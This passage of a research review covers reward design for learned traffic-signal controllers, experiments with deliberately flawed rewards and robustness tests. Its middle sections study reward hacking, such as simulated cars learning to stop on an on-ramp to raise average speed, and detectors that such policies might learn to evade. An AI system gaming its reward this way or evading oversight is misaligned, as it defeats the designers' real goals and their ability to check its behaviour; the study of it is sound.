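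A learner that gave enough weight to later rewards would overcome this, but this one could hardly take them into account, despite a discount factor of 0.99. A deep Q-network learns from the reward it has just received plus an estimate of future rewards, which comes from a frozen copy of the network. Each time the program updates the copy, the estimates extend roughly one decision further into the future. Schumacher and colleagues updated it every 10,000 training steps and trained for about 21,800, so their policies could take account of about three decisions, or 15 seconds. The poor result may be due as much to the learner's short horizon as to the reward.

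They distinguish two ways for a reward to fail. A reward is uninformative if training on it ends well below the best score any of the policies achieved on it, and inexpressive if higher scores do not go with lower emissions. The carbon dioxide reward was perfectly expressive but uninformative. A reward for gentle braking was inexpressive because emissions tended to rise with it (a rank correlation of 0.51), presumably because cars standing at a red light do not brake. This is a mild case of reward hacking.

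How well rewards performed alone did not predict how well they performed in combination. Queue length and braking each performed poorly alone, but an equal mix of the two gave the lowest emissions among the rewards in the main comparison. Speed performed well alone, but adding more than a small amount of queue length to it increased emissions.

### Several signals learning at once

In a network, unlike at an isolated junction, the traffic arriving at a signal depends on the policies of neighbouring signals, which are also changing during training. *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Koohy, Stein and colleagues, 2022) compared eleven rewards in a simulated part of Ingolstadt, Germany, where each signal had its own deep Q-network. It tested each reward over 20 runs, with MOVA, a British actuated system, as the benchmark.

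Drivers waited an average of 163 seconds under MOVA, 34 seconds when the reward was minus the total waiting time, and 29 seconds when that total was divided by the longest wait. A reward of minus queue length gave 67 seconds. A pressure reward gave 275 seconds, which Koohy and colleagues attribute partly to the road layout, since researchers had developed pressure rewards on grids and long avenues. Average speed, which had performed best in Manchester, gave 1,282 seconds. Koohy and colleagues speculate that signals could not learn well from this reward because it did not separate the effects of a signal's own choices from those of a signal upstream, but they did not test this.

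The four best rewards had average waits of 29 to 45 seconds, but the median run under each had a wait of about 20 or 21 seconds, so their ranking is less clear than the averages suggest. They differed mainly in how often and how badly training went wrong.

With 50% more traffic, the best reward was minus the longest current wait multiplied by the queue length. It gave an average wait of 118 seconds, compared with 220 for MOVA and 320 for a reward based on queue length alone. Even with the best reward, results varied far more than MOVA's. Three-quarters of the runs had waits of 108 seconds or less, but a few bad runs raised the average. Adding the longest wait at neighbouring junctions to a longest-wait reward increased the average wait from 182 to 337 seconds.

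### How minor movements lose green time

Koohy and colleagues think the longest-wait term helped because a pure queue reward nearly always favours the busiest direction. *Effects analysis of reward functions on reinforcement learning for traffic signal control* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2022) traces a similar bias to the standard way of averaging delay over a junction, which weights each movement by its traffic. In the invented example below, a controller shifts a few seconds of green from a left turn to the traffic going straight on.

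| | Lanes | Vehicles an hour | Delay before | Delay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 3 | 900 | 40 s | 35 s |
| Left turn | 1 | 300 | 40 s | 52 s |

The average delay weighted by vehicles falls from 40 to 39.25 seconds, so the reward favours the change. However, both movements carry 300 vehicles per lane, and the average weighted by that figure rises to 43.5 seconds. Drivers as a group do lose less time under the change, but a city might still object to making 300 of them wait 12 seconds longer so that 900 can save 5 seconds each.

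Lee and colleagues tested three rewards at two neighbouring junctions in Seoul, using the commercial simulator VISSIM. The first aimed to reduce the vehicle-weighted delay and the second the per-lane version. The third also rewarded a rise in entropy, a measure that is highest when every movement has an equal share of the total delay. These are the queues at one of the junctions, Dogok Station, once traffic had built up:

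| Reward | Average queue | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-weighted delay | 114 m | 61 m |
| Per-lane delay | 77 m | 22 m |
| Per-lane delay and balance | 71 m | 18 m |

Balance required no visible trade-off here, since the average queue shrank along with the spread. A policy that minimised total waiting could not do worse on total waiting than a policy with additional aims, so the first reward probably trained badly. This may be because it gives 1 whenever delay is lower than at the previous step and 0 otherwise, even if delay rises. A policy whose delay alternates between 40 and 60 seconds therefore earns a point every second step, while one that keeps delay at 40 earns nothing. The policies clearly beat fixed-time control, so they cannot have exploited this much, but the reward is a weak guide to good timing.

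At the real junctions, straight-on movements have a minimum green of 40 seconds so that pedestrians can cross. With that minimum, performance under the three rewards differed by less than 3 percent, so Lee and colleagues cut it to 20 seconds to make the differences visible.

Another remedy is to penalise long waits more than proportionally. Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, designed a reward that penalises a wait of w steps by w + αw² in total, where α sets the weight given to fairness. With α at 2, the value they tested, the penalty for one wait of 20 steps is about eight times the penalty for ten waits of 2 steps. Over five training runs in SUMO, this reward lowered both the longest wait and the wait that only 5 percent of drivers exceeded. They warn against taking this too far, because making everyone wait equally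 long would reduce the number of cars the junction can serve.

Singh, Subitha and Kavitha (2026), in *Beyond static snapshots*, tested an entropy term that rewards balanced queues across 21 signals in Ingolstadt. Removing the term raised the variance of the queues from 2.3 to 15.7 and average travel time from 158 to 163 seconds, so balancing the queues again did not slow drivers on average. The term could not work alone, because entropy depends only on how the queue divides between lanes, so ten cars in every lane score the same as one in every lane.

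Reward terms for fairness are still unusual. *FairSCOSCA* (2026), which proposes a fairness adjustment for conventional adaptive signals, describes fairness as largely overlooked in traffic control, though it lists several learned controllers that penalise the longest delay or the variation in waiting times.

### Weighting several aims

A balance term is one more term in a weighted sum, and many designers already use several. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* describes a reward with six terms, including pedestrians' waiting time. Jamil and Nower (2021) compared common rewards and found that one with multiple objectives improved performance. However, a weight has no meaning until the designer fixes the units.

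*Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) gives a weight of 0.7 to waiting, 0.2 to speed and 0.1 to fuel. Its formula first divides waiting time by 200 seconds, speed by 20 metres per second and fuel by 100 millilitres. Ten more seconds of waiting therefore lower the reward by 0.035, the same as losing 3.5 metres per second of speed or burning 35 millilitres more fuel. The accompanying text, however, gives the divisors for speed and fuel as 15 and 50. With those, ten seconds of waiting would equal 17.5 millilitres of fuel, so fuel would count twice as much under the same weight. The formula also caps each term at its maximum. Once waiting time reaches 200 seconds, further waiting doesn't lower the reward, so the policy loses the incentive to reduce it in the worst jams.

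### The 2026 study in Kuwait

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, by Alsaqabi, tests what each term in a weighted reward contributes. It models a junction on Kuwait City's Second Ring Road in SUMO, using hourly vehicle counts from sensors under the road. The phases follow a fixed order, and the policy sets only the length of each green light, between 15 and 60 seconds. The reward adds points for vehicles served and subtracts points for queued vehicles and their waiting time, with equal weights.

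Over a simulated day, each vehicle stood still for an average of 27.2 seconds under the learned policy, 41.5 seconds under the study's actuated controller and 50.7 seconds under fixed-time control. Estimated carbon dioxide emissions per vehicle were 200, 236 and 261 grams, respectively.

Both benchmarks are weaker than the controllers usually given those names. The fixed-time plan has no separate timings for the peaks, and the actuated controller sets each green in proportion to the queue instead of extending it as more vehicles arrive. The results barely changed across five random seeds, but the study lists these as evaluation seeds, so they appear to vary the traffic and not the training. The simulated drivers use SUMO's default settings, and nobody checked the turning traffic against real counts.

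Alsaqabi then trained new policies with parts of the reward removed and tested them at normal demand and at 15 percent above and below it.

| Reward or controller | Average stopped time per vehicle |
|---|---|
| Full reward | 27.8 s |
| Without the waiting penalty | 30.7 s |
| Without the queue penalty | 32.7 s |
| Vehicles served only | 76.6 s |
| Actuated (not learned) | 41.9 s |
| Fixed-time (not learned) | 49.1 s |

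Dropping one penalty did limited harm, as expected if both measure the same waiting, but dropping both made the learned signal far worse than a fixed plan. Alsaqabi argues that without any measure of congestion, the policy had no useful basis for dividing up the green time.

The study's traffic counts support this. In the main comparison, each controller served about 36,225 vehicles a day. The totals differed by only about five vehicles, even though stopped times differed by almost a factor of two, so a reward for vehicles served would be nearly the same for all the controllers.

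Discounting may have made matters worse by favouring long greens, which leave the other traffic waiting at a long red. A policy that always chooses a 60-second green, plus 3 seconds of yellow, serves about 26 vehicles per decision, compared with 7 or 8 for one that always chooses 15 seconds. If both policies serve every vehicle, their totals for the day are equal, but the discount applies per decision, so the discounted total is about 3.5 times as high for the long greens.

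### Why the rankings disagree

*Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) reports a comparison much like the Manchester one, using a deep Q-network at an invented four-arm junction. The table shows its average waits in seconds alongside those from Manchester at peak demand and Ingolstadt at normal demand.

| Reward | Manchester, one junction | Ingolstadt, several junctions | Mundane and colleagues, one junction |
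|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 8.6 | 1,282 | 16.7 |
| Minus queue | 9.0 | 66.6 | 9.3 |
| Minus waiting time | 11.9 | 33.6 | 320.1 |
| Fall in waiting time | 16.6 | not tested | 4.4 |

A different reward function does best in each column. The ranking also depends on the measure. Of the rewards Mundane and colleagues tried, the speed reward had the lowest emissions but not the shortest waits. Their waiting-time reward served only 381 vehicles, compared with 664 under the speed reward, yet it had the shortest average travel time, 22.6 seconds, presumably because the average left out cars that never got through.

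Differences in what the policy can observe may explain some of the disagreement. In the Ingolstadt study, the policy received the total waiting time as an input, and rewards based on waiting did best. In the other two studies, the policy did not receive this input, and a reward of minus waiting time did worse than one of minus queue length. This does not explain why rewarding the fall in waiting time succeeded in the last column.

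The studies also summarise training differently. The Manchester figures come from the best of ten runs, the Ingolstadt figures are averages over 20 runs, including the failures, and Mundane and colleagues averaged over three. Results also depend on traffic demand. In light traffic in Manchester, most of the rewards came within a second of each other and of the simple longest-queue rule.

A comparison at one junction can show that a reward trains badly with a particular learner and roughly how much the choice of reward affects performance there, but not which reward to use at another junction with different sensors or minimum greens. The most consistent result is that rewarding only the number of vehicles served did worse than conventional control, in both Manchester and Kuwait, with different learners and different kinds of action. For the remaining rewards, an engineer would have to repeat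 the comparison at the junction in question, publish every training run, and report waits for each movement, since an average over the whole junction can hide long waits for vehicles turning left.

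## Experiments with deliberately flawed rewards

When a learned signal controller performs badly in a simulator, either its reward was wrong or the program failed to learn from a sound reward, and the results rarely show which. Researchers can separate these causes by choosing a true objective they can calculate, training a policy on a different, proxy reward, and tracking both. If the proxy reward rises while the true objective gets worse, the training worked and the reward is wrong.

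Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine deliberately flawed rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Four concern traffic, and in all four the policy drives vehicles rather than setting signals.

### The car that stopped on the ramp

One of the road layouts is a motorway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car in front. A learned policy sets the acceleration of the rest, based on their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead of and behind them.

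The true objective combines short commutes with gentle acceleration. The proxy reward replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars, which seems nearly equivalent. Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on this proxy, the largest with at least a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. The smaller networks learned to join the motorway, slightly slowing the cars already on it. The larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. This raised average speed, because nobody on the main road had to brake for merging traffic, but it also raised average commute time, because the cars on the ramp made no progress.

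Some invented figures show how both can happen at once:

| | Main road | Ramp | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars merge | 20 cars at 20 m/s | 2 cars at 18 m/s | 19.8 m/s |
| Ramp blocked | 20 cars at 25 m/s | 2 cars at 0 m/s | 22.7 m/s |

Suppose each car has 500 metres to go. If the cars merge, the average trip takes about 25 seconds. If the ramp is blocked, the main-road cars need only 20 seconds, but after ten minutes the average over all 22 cars is 73 seconds and grows by more than 5 seconds every minute after that.

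A stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it has been there, while its travel time keeps growing. Blocking the ramp therefore raises the proxy whenever the main-road cars gain more speed in total than the ramp cars lose. Here the gain is 20 × 5 = 100 and the loss is 2 × 18 = 36. With six cars on the ramp, the loss would be 108 and blocking would lower the proxy. At the merge that Pan and colleagues simulated, main-road cars greatly outnumbered ramp cars.

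### Wrong weights, wrong measure, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort flawed rewards into three kinds. A reward has the wrong weights if it includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by penalizing hard acceleration too little. It has the wrong measure if it uses a different quantity to represent a goal, such as speed instead of commute time. It has the wrong scope if it covers only part of the area or period that matters. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

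| Traffic proxy | Kind of error | Did the true objective fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty on acceleration | Wrong weights | No |
| Too small a penalty on lane changes | Wrong weights | Yes, abruptly |
| Speed in place of commute time | Wrong measure | Yes, abruptly |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes, abruptly |

In the three bad cases, performance on the true objective held up until the networks reached a certain size, then dropped sharply as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. The paper calls these drops "phase transitions", a term from physics unrelated to signal phases. An engineer who had tested a few small networks and extended the trend would have had little warning of the drop.

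The other five proxies come from simulations of pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing and from an Atari game. Across all nine, the true objective got worse in five cases, four of them abruptly. One of the harmless proxies rewarded a game-playing policy for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks survived so much longer that their ordinary game score went up.

Pan and colleagues built the flaws in on purpose, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The simulated worlds are also small. A second road layout, a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one, has 1 to 4 cars driven by a learned policy among 10 to 20 simulated human drivers. "Harmless" refers only to the test with larger networks. A game reward that put too little weight on smooth movement passed that test, but when Pan and colleagues trained a policy on it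 for longer, the true objective rose at first and then fell.

### Finer control made things worse

Besides changing network size, Pan and colleagues varied a policy's capability in the traffic simulation by changing how precisely it could set a car's acceleration. They rounded the policy's choice to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 1 m/s², a choice of 0.4 would become 0, but with a step of 0.1 it would stay 0.4.

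For a network of fixed size, smaller steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true objective. In the pandemic simulation, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, but the proxy reward barely changed and the true objective fell slightly. Better actuators and sensors normally count as upgrades, so a city that installed them would have no obvious reason to recheck the reward.

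### Detecting an aberrant policy

A traffic system on a real road may run without anyone measuring the true objective, so Pan and colleagues tried to identify bad policies from their behaviour alone. Their detectors compare an unknown policy with a trusted one, usually a small network, that people have checked and found acceptable. The trusted policy for the speed proxy had one hidden layer of four units. Every ten steps, the detector compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible action in the unknown policy's current situation, and it assigns a higher suspicion score when the probabilities differ more.

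For the speed proxy at the merge, the test set had 7 policies labelled problematic and 16 labelled acceptable, which makes 112 pairs with one of each. A detector that averaged the gap over the whole run gave the problematic policy the higher score in 59 pairs (53 percent), close to chance. A detector that used the difference between the largest and smallest gap did so in 80 pairs (71 percent). At the bottleneck, averaging was the better method, ranking 89 percent of pairs correctly against 74 percent for the other. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks.

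These detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, so they may also flag a policy that drives better. The test was also easier than real use would be. One of the researchers labelled each policy by its true score relative to the others, and the test set excluded the ambiguous ones. Pan and colleagues add that if designers build a detector into training, the policy may learn to evade it.

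### A proxy that looks fine in ordinary traffic

Checking that the proxy and the true objective rise and fall together may not reveal reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the two in most of their cases, even where reward hacking occurred. The exception was the speed proxy at the merge, which correlated negatively with the true objective.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a positive correlation for the same proxy at the same kind of merge. The results are compatible because they come from different traffic. Pan and colleagues compared totals over 30 runs of a policy in training, once near the start and once when its proxy reward was highest. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two rewards moment by moment while the controlled cars imitated human drivers. People almost never park on an on-ramp, so higher speeds go with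 shorter commutes in ordinary traffic, and a designer who had checked the proxy there would have approved it.

This observation is the basis of their definition of reward hacking, which starts from a reference policy, such as human driving. It has two conditions:

- In the situations that the reference policy encounters, the proxy has a positive correlation r with the true objective.
- A policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true objective than the reference policy does.

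The first condition rules out rewards that were never sensible. Training a policy on the negative of the true objective will produce a terrible policy, but there was no proxy to hack. The second condition excludes policies that fall short of the best possible result but still beat what was there before. For a traffic signal, the obvious reference would be the actuated controller already at the junction.

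### Penalizing unfamiliar situations

If the correlation holds in ordinary traffic but breaks down elsewhere, one remedy is to keep the learned policy near ordinary traffic. Designers can subtract from the proxy reward a penalty that grows as the learned policy departs from the reference policy. The common version of this penalty, also used to train chatbots, measures how differently the two policies would act in a given situation.

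Laidlaw and colleagues argue that comparing actions is not enough, because small differences add up. If a car approaching the merge at 18 m/s brakes at 0.2 m/s² where a human driver would hold a steady speed, the difference is tiny at any moment, but the car stops after 90 seconds. They prove that, within a broad class of penalties based only on actions, none can guarantee an improvement over the reference policy in every environment. Their own penalty compares how much time each policy spends in each combination of situation and action.

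The measure is called the χ² divergence. For each combination, it squares the learned policy's share of time and divides by the reference policy's share, then adds up the results and subtracts 1. Suppose, to simplify, that a car is either stopped on the ramp or moving, and that the reference policy is stopped 1 percent of the time. A learned policy that is stopped 2 percent of the time has a divergence of 0.01, while one that is stopped half the time has a divergence of about 24. The divergence is small for slight departures from the reference policy and large when the learned policy often does something the reference policy almost never does.

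Their main theorem turns this into a guarantee:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. When r is 0.8, the policy that is stopped 2 percent of the time has to raise the proxy by 0.06 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true gain, and the policy that is stopped half the time has to raise it by about 3. If the reference policy never stops on the ramp, the theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that does.

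The table shows the results at the merge, where the policy again controls vehicles. Each figure is the median of five training runs, in thousands, and figures closer to zero are better.

| Training | True objective |
|---|---|
| Reference policy (imitates human driving) | −2.28 |
| Speed proxy, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Speed proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| Speed proxy, penalty on situations | −2.18 |
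| Speed proxy, penalty on both together | −1.15 |
| True objective used as the reward | −0.93 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse, and the combined one came closest to matching the results of training on the true objective. But the penalty on actions did nearly as well, and the penalty on situations alone hardly beat the reference policy, so the traffic results give the theory only modest support. The insulin simulation supports it better, because there the penalty on actions did not improve on the reference policy, while the combined penalty cut the loss by about a third.

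The results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty. With the penalty on actions, a strength of 0.00004 gave −50.84 and a strength of 0.0001 gave −1.29. Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method at its best strength, which they found by measuring the true objective. A designer who could do that on a real road could train on the true objective instead of the proxy.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

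Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more pessimistic approach. They consider every possible reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. If r is right, the true objective should be one of these rewards, but the designer doesn't know which. The method finds the reward under which the current policy does worst, trains the policy to do better under that reward, and repeats.

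This sounds like an endless search, but the worst reward has an exact formula, so the policy can simply maximize

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

That is close to the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues. The main change is subtracting the squared proxy gain from the divergence, which reduces the penalty for departures that raise the proxy efficiently.

Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier experiments. Neither method can calculate the divergence directly in a large simulation, so both estimate it from the output of a second network. This network is trained to distinguish the learned policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. In the original code, its error in the traffic simulation stayed at about 1.4, which is what guessing would give. The penalty on unfamiliar situations may therefore have been based on very poor estimates of the divergence. Liu and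 colleagues trained the network for much longer, both for their own method and a second version of the old one.

| Method | True objective | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | 0 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, original | −666 | −19,600 |
| The same, second network trained longer | −799 | −13,500 |
| Worst-case method | −750 | −268 |
| Worst-case method, weighted sums only | −675 | −11,900 |

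(The scale of the true objective differs from the one in the previous table. The last column is in standard deviations of reward under the reference policy, which scores zero by definition. It leaves out runs that reached situations the reference policy never visited.)

The worst-case method improved the worst case about seventyfold but did somewhat worse on the true objective. All four learned policies beat the reference policy on the true objective, so none was reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. However, the worst-case method's policy still had a worst-case score of −268. This is far below zero, so under some reward that fits the assumptions, the policy would score much worse than plain imitation of human drivers. The method's guarantee therefore does not show that the policy is safe.

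Many of those rewards are absurd, though, because nobody's true objective for a motorway assigns an arbitrary number to every combination of speeds and positions. The last row of the table comes from a version that trains only against weighted sums of speed, acceleration and headway (the gap between vehicles). When Liu and colleagues restricted the worst case to such sums, the scores were much higher: −0.69 for the original method of Laidlaw and colleagues, −0.06 for the general worst-case method, and +0.20 for the weighted-sum version. The weighted-sum policy beat the reference under every reward of this kind. When commute time, which it had not trained on, replaced speed in the sums, its score fell to −0.12, while the general method stayed at −0.06.

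The designer still has to guess r. Liu and colleagues trained policies at nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.3, which had the best worst-case score. Choosing r this way doesn't require knowing the true objective, which is an advantage over tuning the penalty by results. The policy trained at 0.3 beat the reference on the true objective, but the only other value that did so was 0.4. The other seven values produced policies worse than imitation, even though the method is meant to prevent reward hacking.

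All of these studies could report whether a remedy worked because the researchers wrote the true objective themselves. The insulin simulation shows most clearly how much that judgement depends on their choice of objective. Pan and colleagues treated the cost of treatment as the true objective and the patient's health risk as the flawed proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse. Reward hacking appeared in both cases. For a road, someone would first have to decide how much a minute on the ramp matters compared with a minute on the motorway, which no training method can determine.

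### Why rewarding speed worked at a junction

The speed reward that failed at the merge gave some of the shortest waits at the signalised junction in Greater Manchester. The signal did not learn to hold a quiet side street at red, although this seems equivalent to blocking a ramp.

The signal's mandatory stages may have closed the loophole, though none of the studies tested this. A policy can keep a car standing on a ramp indefinitely, whereas a signal has to follow a fixed order of phases with minimum greens. But these rules only govern what happens once the signal changes and don't force it to change. Unless the Manchester controller also had a maximum green, the policy could have extended one street's green indefinitely. The Ingolstadt results also weigh against this explanation, because the speed reward there led to the kind of extreme waits that streets stuck at red would produce, although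 the researchers suspected a different cause.

Another possible explanation, also an inference, comes from the arithmetic of the merge. In the invented example, blocking gives the higher reward with up to five stopped cars, but not with six. A side street with steady traffic soon has more than five cars waiting, and each one lowers the average speed until switching the signal gives the higher reward. On a ramp with little traffic, that may never happen. If this is right, the speed reward is safe at a junction only while every approach is reasonably busy, and a driver who arrives alone on the side street at night could be left waiting.

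The reward may also have had a loophole that the learner did not find. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, cars controlled by small networks merged well under the same reward that led larger networks to stop their cars. The Manchester policy had only two choices at each decision, and its low discount factor gave little weight to later rewards.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could retrain the Manchester signal on the speed reward, varying the stage rules, the side-street traffic and the size of the network one at a time, and record the longest wait on each approach. Whichever explanation is correct, a city could close the loophole now by setting a fixed limit on how long any approach can stay at red.

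## Tests that change the simulated environment

A traffic signal controller that does well at the simulated junction and in the traffic it trained on may do badly in other conditions. Robustness is how well performance holds when conditions differ from those in training. Researchers test it by changing the junction, the traffic demand, the sensors or the road itself. The learned controllers in the tests below all set traffic signals and were trained by reinforcement learning in simulators.

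### 164 junctions in Salt Lake City

Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the simulated junction. They used maps and traffic counts for 345 signalised junctions in Salt Lake City to build 164 distinct types, which differ in number of lanes, speed limit, road length, traffic volume, and the numbers of left-turn and right-turn lanes. They compared four learned controllers with max pressure and a tuned fixed-time plan. Each score is the average delay per vehicle divided by the average delay under an untuned fixed-time plan, so 1 means equal delay and lower is better.

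One of the learned controllers, IPPO, runs proximal policy optimization separately at each junction. It scored 0.84 on a single junction in Ingolstadt often used as a benchmark, but about 1.7 across the 164 types, the worst of the six controllers. The tuned fixed-time plan and max pressure both beat all four learned controllers.

The overall score weights each type by how common it is in the city. Some invented figures show how one junction can mislead:

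| Junction type | Share of junctions | Learned controller | Tuned fixed-time plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small crossroads | 50% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Crossroads with turning lanes | 30% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Wide, busy junction | 20% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted average | | 1.56 | 0.92 |

Anyone who tested only the small crossroads would choose the learned controller. Half of its 1.56 average comes from the wide junctions, and without them it would average 0.95. A score of 1.7 could therefore mean mediocre control everywhere or terrible control at a few junctions, so Jayawardana and colleagues recommend publishing the whole spread of scores. The weights are also a choice. Here they are based on the number of junctions of each type, so a quiet crossroads counts as much as a busy one of an equally common type.

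The training method itself worked at some junctions and failed at others. The poor scores did not come from moving a policy to an unfamiliar junction, because each controller was trained from scratch on each junction type. They may have occurred because researchers had chosen the method's settings on a few benchmark junctions. Jayawardana and colleagues similarly suggest that, for simulated robots, reward weights that suit a light pendulum may not suit a heavy one.

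They warn that the result should not be taken as evidence against reinforcement learning for traffic signals in general. The traffic data are also weak. Volumes come from annual averages, and the published summary gives a mean inflow of 73.5 vehicles an hour with a standard deviation of 774. These figures can hardly both be right, so it is unclear how busy the junctions were.

Testing four controllers this way on 164 junction types takes at least 656 training runs. Jayawardana and colleagues found that grouping similar junctions and testing one from each group gave a reasonable estimate with about half as many runs.

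### Unfamiliar demand

Newer learned controllers can beat a stronger benchmark, at least at one junction. In the March 2026 study, Kwesiga and colleagues compared two learned policies with actuated control whose timings were optimised separately for each traffic pattern. They trained one policy on a single pattern and the other on three, including that one. On the shared pattern, the policies cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent, depending on the movement, and performed about equally well. The policy trained on three patterns took longer to train, levelling off after about 1,250 episodes instead of 500.

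Kwesiga and colleagues chose unfamiliar traffic using a distance that measures how much two traffic patterns differ, where 0 means identical. The table gives the distances for the three test patterns.

| Test pattern | Distance from the single training pattern | Distance from the nearest of the three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Both policies beat actuated control on most movements |
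| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | The three-pattern policy did better than the other on busy movements |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | The single-pattern policy did worse than actuated control on two eastbound movements |

Training on varied traffic clearly helped, but it also meant that every test was fairly close to traffic the policy had trained on. The three-pattern policy was never tested at a distance above 0.35, so its performance at 0.6, where the other policy did poorly, is unknown. The junction is also hypothetical, its simulated drivers are uncalibrated, and the Salt Lake City results show that one junction may be a poor guide to others.

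Song, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*, asked how much traffic a controller can handle before queues grow without limit. They call the set of demands it can handle its capacity region. Outside that region, comparing average travel times means little because they keep rising for as long as the simulation runs.

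Their main test used three junctions in a row, with one lane in each direction and no turning. They trained three kinds of controller: a single policy for the whole corridor, a separate policy for each junction, and the same policy at every junction. Training used a single demand level of 700 vehicles an hour on each approach road, close to the most that max pressure could handle. When they then varied the demand, all three kinds stayed stable over a substantially larger range than max pressure.

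The theorem that max pressure is stable whenever any signal plan could be stable assumes that changing phase takes no time, so this result does not contradict it. In this simulation, signals could change every 17 seconds, with 2 seconds of amber at each change. A signal that changes at every opportunity has green for 88 percent of the time, while one that changes at every third opportunity has green for 96 percent. The learned controllers may have gained capacity by changing less often in heavy traffic, although Song and colleagues do not report how often they changed. Song and colleagues attribute part of max pressure's poor performance to the corridor, because main-street traffic has to pass several signals.

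They also copied the shared policy to a corridor of 13 junctions. With the junctions 700 metres apart, about 57 percent of the main-street vehicles got through without stopping. At a single junction 93 percent did, so 13 unconnected junctions would let only about 39 percent through without stopping (0.93¹³). The signals formed a partial green wave without communicating. However, side-street traffic was light and main-street traffic ran in only one direction, which makes a green wave much easier.

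### Blocked lanes

When a crash or roadworks blocks a lane, fewer cars can get through on a green light. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) simulated two random incidents per one-hour episode in SUMO. Drivers who learned of an incident might take another route, and those who passed it slowed to about 8 km/h.

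The table shows average travel times in seconds for four of the five networks, without and then with incidents. The greedy rule, which involves no learning, gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles. IDQN gives each junction its own deep Q-network, and FMA2C adds regional controllers that set goals for the junctions.

| Network | Fixed-time | Greedy rule | IDQN (learned) | FMA2C (learned) |
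|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented grid, 16 junctions | 205 → 214 | 145 → 161 | 146 → 192 | 216 → 234 |
| Cologne, 3 junctions | 76 → 117 | 135 → 158 | 92 → 150 | 88 → 127 |
| Cologne, 8 junctions | 115 → 129 | 85 → 93 | 86 → 102 | 98 → 109 |
| Ingolstadt, 21 junctions | 295 → 309 | 302 → 334 | 243 → 263 | 253 → 282 |

With incidents, a conventional controller was fastest in three of these networks, and learned control was clearly faster only in the largest. This remains true when the study's two other learned methods are included. The figures for the learned controllers also overstate their performance, because each is an average over the best stretch of consecutive training episodes.

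When Nguyen and colleagues froze the policies and tested them with incidents, those trained in normal traffic often did better than those trained with incidents. They suggest that training with incidents had adapted the policies to those particular incidents.

An earlier study, *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019), found the opposite. It simulated one junction in the commercial simulator Aimsun, with demand taken from a real junction, and blocked part of the same approach during the same two hours of every four-hour episode. A policy trained in normal traffic did far worse during the blockage, with travel times almost tripling in extreme cases. A policy trained with the blockage averaged 258 seconds, compared with 324 for actuated control.

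The two results are consistent if a policy can learn to handle a particular incident but not incidents in general. Rodrigues and Azevedo repeated one incident, while Nguyen and colleagues varied the place, time and number of blocked lanes. Incidents in a real city also vary. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a controller needs an explicit way of recognising an incident, which exposure during training does not provide.

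The junction in the 2019 study also saw demand surges, and the policy's advantage varied a good deal even though it trained on each situation:

| Situation | Actuated control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weekday morning | 300 s | 202 s |
| 30 percent less traffic | 171 s | 168 s |
| Crowd arriving for an event | 304 s | 238 s |
| Crowd leaving an event | 319 s | 306 s |

A comparison on the ordinary morning alone would have suggested a one-third cut in travel time. In light traffic the gain almost vanished.

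Letting the policy keep learning may be too slow a remedy. Rodrigues and Azevedo took a policy trained in ordinary traffic and continued its training with a crowd leaving an event. The policy adapted within a couple of episodes, or about eight hours of traffic, but the surge lasted only two hours. In the grid tested by Nguyen and colleagues, average travel time under IDQN rose from about 150 to nearly 400 seconds when incidents began, even though training continued. FMA2C kept improving in the largest network and settled at about 303 seconds. That was better than the greedy rule's 334 seconds but close to the 309 seconds of a fixed plan, which needed no learning.

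### Faulty and missing sensors

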